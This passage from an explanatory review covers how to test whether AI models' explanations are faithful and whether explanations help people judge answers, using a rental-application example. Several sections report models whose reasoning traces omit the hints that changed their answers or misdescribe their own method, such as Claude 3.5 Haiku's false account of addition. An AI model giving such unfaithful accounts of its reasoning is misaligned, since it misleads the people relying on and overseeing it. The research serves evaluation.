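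Much of what the other metrics detected was whether the answer was wrong. Of the traces labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer (52% in an earlier version of the collection). Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful traces gave a score of 0.696, at least as high as any of these metrics. Among wrong answers, none of them distinguished honest mistakes from unfaithful traces better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, which judged each trace without seeing the correct answer, did better, scoring 0.830 on traces with correct answers but 0.679 on those with wrong ones. Someone contesting a mistaken decision would therefore be relying on the judge in the cases where it performed worse.

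These labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, because the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct, and this may have influenced how they judged the reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the step-removal test without human labels, using traces from questions that a model had answered correctly only after receiving a hint. The metric's scores were again the reverse of what they should have been. However, when they ran the model again without the hint, it failed twice in a row on only 25% to 29% of these questions, so it may not have needed the hint for most of them.

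### Do the metrics measure the same thing?

Different metrics can disagree about the same trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a later paper by Zaman and Srivastava, applied two other metrics, Filler Tokens and unlearning, to traces that had failed a planted-cue test. Unlearning removes the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning rated as faithful at least half of the traces it could assess, on every task and with every type of hint. For Gemma 3 4B, Filler Tokens gave more favourable results than unlearning.

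The metrics don't necessarily contradict one another, because a trace can affect an answer and still leave out a cue. The planted-cue test checks for an omission, while the other two check for a connection between the trace and the answer. The planted-cue test is more useful to Pereira because the explanation she received left out the address gap.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, looked for a common factor in another way. If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Their method, FaithMATE, has a model write several traces for each question and uses one metric to pick the most and least faithful. It trains the model to write traces like the most faithful one and, in one version, also to avoid traces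 like the least faithful. It then scores the new traces on all six metrics.

The researchers tested three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained the models on one of the four metrics that alter a trace and checked whether each of the other three improved. It did in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with about 36 if training had moved the scores at random. The metrics therefore have something in common, but not enough for a tester to use one in place of another. Training for Adding Mistakes made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on Adding Mistakes if its answer changes when the trace does, and well on Paraphrasing if its answer stays the same.

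Training for the unlearning metric gave more consistent gains, improving the metrics that work on the input or the trace in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest the unlearning metric as a better training target. But the gains were often small. With the better of the two training methods, they averaged 0.020 on metrics that mostly run from −1 to 1.

Combining two trained models had a much larger effect. With two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the Early Answering score rose from 0.121 to 0.376 and the Filler Tokens score from 0.155 to 0.380, while the Paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero. These results do not establish that the traces became three times as faithful, because Sun and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether any of the metrics is valid, and metrics that improve together could share the same flaw.

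Larger models show a similar limit. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B to write reasoning traces that would let a reader predict their behaviour. Training on some planted cues helped with new ones, but gains did not carry over between planted cues and altered questions that a language model had written. An improvement on planted cues is therefore weak evidence about how a model explains ordinary decisions.

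### Three assumptions behind changing the input

Jacovi and Goldberg found that faithfulness tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without claiming that they are true. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models.

Under the *model assumption*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is the basis for judging an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict the model's outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that one model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt on different runs. A different answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean different reasoning.

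Running a model many times on each question can deal with much of this problem. Mayne and colleagues did this with two models and calculated how well a reader could do by always predicting the most common answer. Randomness would limit this ideal reader to a Normalized Simulatability Gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but real predictors given explanations achieved only 35.6% and 34.9%.

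A more serious weakness of the model assumption is that models can give the same answer for different reasons. The Berlin and London versions both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. A tester can tell them apart by asking whether Berlin is the capital, but only if the tester thinks of that question.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A tester who accepts it can reject a method that gives very different explanations for two nearly identical decisions. But a model can process two inputs very differently even when they look almost identical to a person. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an output, and that adding "Please answer this question" or asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate.

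A tester can allow for this with a control edit. To close Pereira's address gap, the company has to rewrite some dates, and the new wording alone might affect her score. As a control, the company could rewrite the dates in another format without closing the gap. If that raised her score from 48 to 50, while closing the gap raised it to 66, the wording could explain only a small part of the 18-point rise.

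Tests that delete highlighted words depend on the *linearity assumption*, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models may still classify a review as positive or negative after all the words that express an opinion have been removed. But if the explanation had cited those words, the test would have correctly shown that the explanation was false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept.

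The assumption of independence is harder to defend, since two factors that are each enough for a rejection can both appear irrelevant when a tester removes one at a time. The tester could remove both together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Heavily edited text can also make the model behave in ways the original would not, such as refusing to answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. That conclusion seems too strong, since repeated runs, control edits and combined changes address much of their criticism. But their objections are strong reasons to doubt any result that comes from one edit and one run.

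### Do the tests stop working as models improve?

A test that plants a cue yields data only when the cue changes the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests, along with tests that look for errors in reasoning, depend on weaknesses that disappear as models become more capable, which they call the vanishing signal problem. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that recent models often ignore planted hints. It adds that Anthropic's later reports on its models contain qualitative audits instead of hint tests.

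A model that follows fewer hints is not necessarily more likely to acknowledge the ones it does follow. According to *Value Leakage*, OpenAI still reported unfaithful reasoning in GPT-5.5 when a hint had affected the answer. Hints also still changed many answers in the models that Young tested in 2026, though the number depended on the hint. A leaked answer key changed 3,232 answers, while a claim that the model had previously chosen the suggested answer changed only 650. The models acknowledged the second hint much less often. If a tester dropped that hint because it rarely changed answers, the remaining results would make the models look more faithful than they were.

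One way to address the vanishing signal problem is to test models with changes that ought to affect the answer. A professor's opinion may not affect a better model's answer, but a patient's age or an applicant's income still should. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared real records that differed in one or two features. This kind of test doesn't depend on the model making a mistake, so it should keep working as models improve.

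Testers can also measure smaller effects by recording how far the answer's probability moved, not only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two approaches for the four metrics that alter a trace, and the finer measure had higher causal diagnosticity for every metric on every task. For Qwen on fact checking, the Filler Tokens score rose from 0.008 to 0.824. On the other tasks, however, most of the improved scores were still close to 0.5, so finer measurement doesn't ensure that a test measures faithfulness.

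Testers can also sample more explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace may omit a hint because any short account leaves things out. If so, some of the model's other traces for the same question should mention it. The paper generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

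Here n is the number of traces that followed the hint, c is how many of those mention it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in data attached to the question, extra traces made almost no difference. The paper treats improvement with extra traces as a sign of incompleteness, and lack of improvement as closer to real unfaithfulness.

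Faithful@16 can be high even when individual explanations are poor. If only 13 of 100 traces mentioned the hint, the formula would give about 0.91. The measure may help a researcher find out what a model can mention, but Pereira received one explanation, so the relevant number for her is 13%.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some false explanations pass every test that changes the input. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely claimed to add by carrying the 1. A reader who believed this would correctly predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right. Anthropic's researchers had to examine the model's internal calculation to find the real method, which combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit.

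*SIFT* (2026) proves the general result that if two mechanisms respond identically to every change a tester can make, no score based on those responses can tell them apart. Whether this result applies depends on which changes are available. If the tester could find sums that the model gets wrong, those sums might separate the two accounts of addition, because a bad estimate and a forgotten carry would probably produce different errors.

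This kind of unfaithfulness matters more to a researcher than to Pereira. If two mechanisms gave the same score to every possible version of her application, she would need the same changes to get the flat under either of them. An explanation that names the wrong part of the application would hurt her, and a test that changes the input can detect that error.

Evidence from inside a model can also support an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. Hints could still influence the answer through a trace that never mentioned them. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, even though it omitted the source of that influence. For someone judging the answer, such a trace is better than one with no effect on it, but it would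 not have told Pereira about the address gap.

Angdembay and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could distinguish honest mistakes from unfaithful ones, which none of the metrics could do. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of the GPT-4o-mini judge (0.05), and combining the two worked modestly better than the judge alone. This suggests that the activations contain information about faithfulness that the judge could not get from the text.

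The finding came from only 144 traces, and it did not hold for every model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes worked on correct answers but had no detectable success on wrong ones. Probes can also learn the wrong thing from artificial examples. The researchers told seven models to choose an answer first and then write reasoning to support it. Probes trained on these traces easily detected them in all seven models, but the training did not help them detect traces that people had labelled unfaithful. Training probes on answers that a hint had changed did help, but only in some settings.

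Even a successful probe only shows that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which the developers of commercial models generally don't provide. A property company that rents access to such a model could change Pereira's application and run the model again, but it couldn't examine the activations.

### Can a model report on its own workings?

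A model could explain itself better than an outside observer if it had information about itself that the observer lacked. Researchers call this introspection or privileged access. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the first one's actual answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did on simple tasks, which suggests it had information about itself that the second could not learn from those answers. The method did not work on more complex tasks.

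Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for introspection more directly in experiments published in October 2025. He inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into Claude models while they were running and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The concept did not appear in the prompt, so a model couldn't name it by rereading the text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, identified the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. This is evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but the models usually failed, and naming an inserted concept is much simpler than identifying what lowered a score.

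Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over substitutes, which could be a sign of the same ability. They considered whether the advantage came from the models' access to their hidden reasoning traces. That can't fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models, which write no such traces, also had an advantage.

These results don't rule out a more ordinary explanation. A model that gave a lot of weight to salary when it answered may do so again when it rereads the case to explain its answer. It could then mention salary without any access to the original calculation. Lindsey's experiment is harder to explain this way, because the inserted concept was not part of the case.

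Either possibility weakens Sarkar's argument that language models cannot explain themselves. Experiments can show how much a model's own explanation adds, and the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured was small.

### Is a justification enough?

Sarkar and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* agree that a model's explanation is not a trace of its activations. Sarkar warns that mistaking it for a real explanation can cause significant harm, and proposes guardrails for when users ask a model to explain itself. But the other paper argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want a justification rather than a trace, and that a model's reasons are correct if they fit the facts of the subject.

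Each position suits some questions. A student who asks why a proof works needs a sound argument, and can check it without knowing anything about the model's activations. A researcher who wants to know how a model adds needs a description of the mechanism the model uses, and a textbook account of addition would mislead them.

Pereira wants to know which part of her application made the difference. She doesn't need a report on activations, and she isn't asking whether a low income is a sensible reason for caution. The company can answer her question by running altered versions of the application through the model, without looking inside the model or settling whether it can introspect.

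## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The leasing agent needs to know whether 48 is a sound score, and an explanation might help her judge that even if it leaves out what caused the score. Researchers study this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from a model, with and without explanations, and recording which answers they accept. The results depend heavily on how they measure success.

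### Why agreement, trust and accuracy can mislead

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, R the share of right answers that people accept, and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

agreement = p × R + (1 − p) × W

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

gap = R − W

Accuracy here is how often people make the correct call, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. W measures overreliance.

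Suppose an explanation raises both R, the share of right answers people accept, and W, the share of wrong answers they accept, from 70% to 90%. Agreement rises by 20 percentage points, but people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones because the gap between R and W is still zero. If the model is right 80% of the time, accuracy still rises from 62% to 74%, because most of the extra answers people accept are right. They would have scored 80% by accepting every answer unread. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 42% to 34%. A study therefore has to report R and W separately.

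A study of caseworkers shows how much an overall figure can leave out. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance. A control group answered without a chatbot. The others saw chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had fixed in advance so that between 53% and 100% were right.

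Caseworkers averaged 49% accuracy without suggestions and 70% with them. But on easy questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right 30% of the time, compared with 75% for the control group. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy also fell with wrong suggestions on medium and hard questions.

The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in their agreement with good and bad chatbots. The experiment didn't vary whether suggestions came with explanations, so it can't show what explanations add. It does show that trained staff may not notice when a system is poor, and that asking them whether they trust it won't reveal the problem.

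Some experiments include no wrong answers. In the first experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), every statement was correct, and people rated the statements as more accurate when they came with citations. Higher ratings are desirable for correct statements, but people who believed anything with a citation would also have given them. The second experiment therefore included four wrong statements among its ten and measured ratings of right and wrong statements separately.

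### Is it always a mistake to accept a wrong answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging people's reliance on a model by whether each answer turned out to be right. In its example, an AI system predicts repayment for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, the lender was right to rely on the system in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the applications at the time.

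They prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare cases where the system is wrong. By this standard, some of the caseworkers relied on the chatbot too little. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65%.

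This is a sensible standard for judging a person's decision, but someone can meet it by always deferring to the better system, without reading any explanations. Researchers still need to compare R and W over many answers to find out whether explanations inform people.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The worry that explanations persuade people without informing them is older than current language models. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. People who saw the explanations outperformed both the system and people working alone, but according to Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study, so did people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. In 2024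 Chenglei Si and colleagues reported a similar increase in reliance when language models explained their answers to people checking facts, but they had only 16 participants in each condition.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four formats: alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, and with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves.

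The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column, which is not in the paper, subtracts the second percentage from the first.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right (R) | Accepted when wrong (W) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

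The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and people often found the wrong answer more plausible.

Explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. For right answers without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.8, a statistically significant effect. The rise for wrong answers was smaller, at 4.6 points, and the main analysis doesn't test it separately. Each percentage is based on 308 responses, so a rise of that size could be due to chance. The common summary that explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike is correct about the direction, but it omits that the gap between them widened modestly in favor of right answers.

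Unlike explanations, sources both lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by 10 points, and raised acceptance of right ones, by 6. When the response already had sources, adding an explanation brought acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%. A company that wants its staff to catch errors might therefore do better to show sources without an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly remarks that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI system's answer. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if the response had no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The quality of the links also mattered, since they all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

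Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may also have been easier to get right.

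Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask Theta one about 71% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. This could be the most harmful effect for the leasing agent, because asking Pereira about her address history would tell the agent more than the explanation does.

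### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation that argues only for the model's answer gives readers little reason to doubt that answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether adding arguments against the answer would help. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

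Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four wrong. The participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer and a post-hoc explanation of why it was correct
- the answer and arguments both for and against it
- the answer and a summary of the model's reasoning trace
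- the answer and the full trace.

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations. For the one-sided explanations, its instructions were to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The one-sided explanation derived this line by line. The two-sided version summarised the derivation and listed ways it might have gone wrong, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but didn't establish that anyone had made such an error. A reader who couldn't do the integral would still have had to decide which side sounded stronger.

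The first two columns below come from the study. The third is again a simple subtraction that the paper does not report.

| What people saw | Accepted when right (R) | Accepted when wrong (W) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
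| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

### Do only two-sided explanations inform people?

All four kinds of explanation that Palod and colleagues tested widened the gap between people's judgments of right and wrong answers, by between 8.8 and 14.8 points. The full trace widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did. These results don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

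The paper's main measure, false trust, leads to the same objection. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and every explanation lowered it. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

The sample is too small to rank the conditions. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 points either way, before allowing for each person having made eight judgements. The paper's significance tests compare each condition only with the two-sided explanation, so they don't test whether the trace, the summary or the one-sided explanation was better than no explanation. They also don't test the gap itself.

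In those tests, people with two-sided explanations judged answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). This result is fragile, because the paper's plain comparison of the two percentages gives a difference of 7.3 points with a range of −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the two-sided explanation and the trace (p = 0.933). People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than with the answer only (p = 0.156) or the trace (p = 0.139).

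The best-supported finding is therefore narrower than the paper's conclusion. When a model explains its answer after the fact, arguments on both sides seem to protect people from wrong answers better than arguments on one side. People accepted more wrong answers than they did with no explanation only when the explanation was one-sided, though the difference was just 3.8 points.

Two explanations can produce the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers and still suit different uses. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The two-sided explanation moved each rate by about 7 points in the desired direction, so it is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. But if the model were right 95% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would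 judge correctly 74% of the time with the trace and 67% with the two-sided explanation, because the trace leads them to accept more right answers.

The participants also rated whether each explanation or trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful 83% of the time and the trace only 56.5%, although only the trace came from the model that had produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Slightly more than half of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. Traces may be useful partly because they sometimes look bad when the answer is bad, whereas a polished explanation would hide the problem.

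Accuracy also varied with how well people knew the problem. Those who believed they knew the answer did best with no explanation, at 80%. Those who couldn't solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with the answer only, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation, 56.7% with the two-sided one and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but people who can't solve the problem resemble most users who turn to a model for help, and their accuracy with the one-sided explanation was close to chance.

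### Length, confidence and hedging

People also judge explanations by features that have little to do with their content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

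The study separates two abilities that a single accuracy figure would mix. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To measure it, the researchers sort the estimates into M bands of confidence and calculate:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confidence in band m − accuracy in band m|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in band m and N is the total number of estimates. If people are 90% sure of half the answers and 60% of those are right, and they are 50% sure of the other half and 50% of those are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

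Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher estimates than wrong ones. The researchers measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Discrimination is separate from calibration. For example, someone who says "55%" about every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

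With ordinary explanations, people's discrimination scores for the three models were between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations mostly did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how much confidence the wording expressed. People were more confident after long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones (24 to 34 words), and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

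Stating the model's confidence worked better. The researchers simulated showing each reader "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's own probability, and both calibration and discrimination improved. But people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had no better answer of their own. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

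Fok and Weld give an example of the same problem. Avery classifies images correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both work with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and classify the remaining images themselves, so Avery's overall accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Spotting a wrong answer helps a person only if they also have some way to find a better one.

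### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system's answer is that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze to check this. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Such an explanation can help even when the system is less accurate than the person.

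A small change to the question removes the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the system names the nearest one, drawing the path to that exit doesn't prove that the other two are farther away. The person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Most explanations in decision-making do little to help a reader check the answer. A feature attribution that highlights the words behind a verdict on a film review describes how the system reached the verdict, but the highlighted words can look convincing even when the verdict is wrong. An explanation can also contain an obvious mistake when the answer is right, which can lead a reader to reject a correct answer. On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning matters little for a single decision. If a system proposes a path and the path is open, the explanation is good enough even if it has nothing to do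 with how the system found the path.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. Explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

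Later experiments by Kim and colleagues offer a better test, and their results mostly fit the idea that people accept fewer wrong answers when they can check them. Ordinary explanations did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but sources did, and so did the population figures for Brazil, which let people check the answer without leaving the page. However, even people who ignored the links did slightly better than people who had none, so checking the sources doesn't explain all of the improvement.

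*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. People answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI system. The first column of figures shows how often they agreed with the system when it was right, and the second shows how often they corrected it when it was wrong.

| Help from the system | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
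|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers. Judging from the percentages, the system was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with these explanations did considerably better than the system. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

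Verifiability could account for this. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. But *In Search of Verifiability*, in its table of earlier studies, classifies written explanations on another logical-reasoning task as not allowing verification. If researchers decide whether such explanations are checkable by looking at whether they helped, the theory can't predict which explanations will help. Researchers need a measure of checkability they can apply beforehand, such as how quickly and accurately people can confirm an answer when given the explanation.

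The result from Palod and colleagues is harder to explain. They chose participants who couldn't verify the answers, yet every explanation widened the gap. The sample was small, so this may be chance. Or the participants may have been able to check some of the steps. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree that depends on what the reader knows. A mathematician can easily check a line-by-line integration, while someone who has forgotten calculus would find it almost impossible.

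The hedging experiment suggests an exception. "I am not sure" doesn't help anyone verify an answer, but it did help people tell which answers to doubt. It failed to improve their decisions only because they couldn't act on that doubt. But a leasing agent warned that the score was unreliable could call the previous landlord or ask a colleague to assess the application without it. An explanation can therefore help her either check the answer or recognize when to look elsewhere.

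### A score with no answer to check

The questions in these experiments had known answers, but Pereira's score is a prediction. Nobody can yet know whether she would pay her rent on time, and the company will never find out because it rejected her. Fok and Weld point out that no explanation can remove this kind of uncertainty, since the outcome also depends on things not in the file.

The agent can check the facts in the explanation and confirm that Pereira's income is low relative to the rent and that her job is recent. The agent may then reject the application more confidently than if she had seen only the score. But checking two entries on a form doesn't show that people with such entries miss more payments, or that the score depended on those entries.

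An explanation modelled on the more successful conditions would give the case against the score as well as the case for it, so it would probably mention the good reference from the last landlord, which the original left out. It would also link each point to the page of the application it came from. If one of those links led to the list of previous addresses, the agent might notice the four missing months and ask Pereira about them.

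## Does an explained refusal tell the applicant what to change?

Pereira still needs a flat, so she wants to know what she could change to get a different answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes this one of three aims of an explanation, along with helping people understand a decision and giving them grounds to contest it. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. The applicant can use that explanation without knowing how the model works.

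Recourse is a change that the decision subject can make and that would reverse the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argue that it has to be measured against what a person can actually do. An applicant can pay off a debt but can't become younger, and can earn a doctorate but can't lose one. Their method searches for the easiest change that works:

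minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

One method searches the changes open to a refused applicant for any that would lead the model to approve the application. In a hypothetical example, a refused borrower could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, by cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account. If the search finds nothing, that proves the applicant has no available way to reverse the refusal. The proof relies on the model being linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model.

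### Reasons without recourse

Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons for a refusal. They often choose these reasons by running a feature attribution method and listing the inputs with the highest scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, show that this can produce "reasons without recourse". For one person whom a credit model turned down, the four highest-scoring factors included age, and no change to any of the four would have led to approval. Changes to two unlisted factors, monthly income and having several lines of credit, would have.

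They propose ranking factors by a different number:

responsiveness = (possible changes to one factor that lead to approval) ÷ (possible changes to that factor)

In one worked example, the model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

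Sometimes every factor scores 0, which means either that nothing the applicant does will help or that the applicant has to change two or more things at once. The applicant cannot tell which from a letter that lists reasons one by one.

### A family with two grounds against it

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studies refusals with several independent grounds. In the opening case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, receives the rules and the application. Its explanation is that the family's assets exceed $100,000, which rules out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors".

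That explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

| Assets | Suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Owned | Refused |
| Under the limit | Owned | Refused |
| Over the limit | Not owned | Refused |
| Under the limit | Not owned | Accepted |

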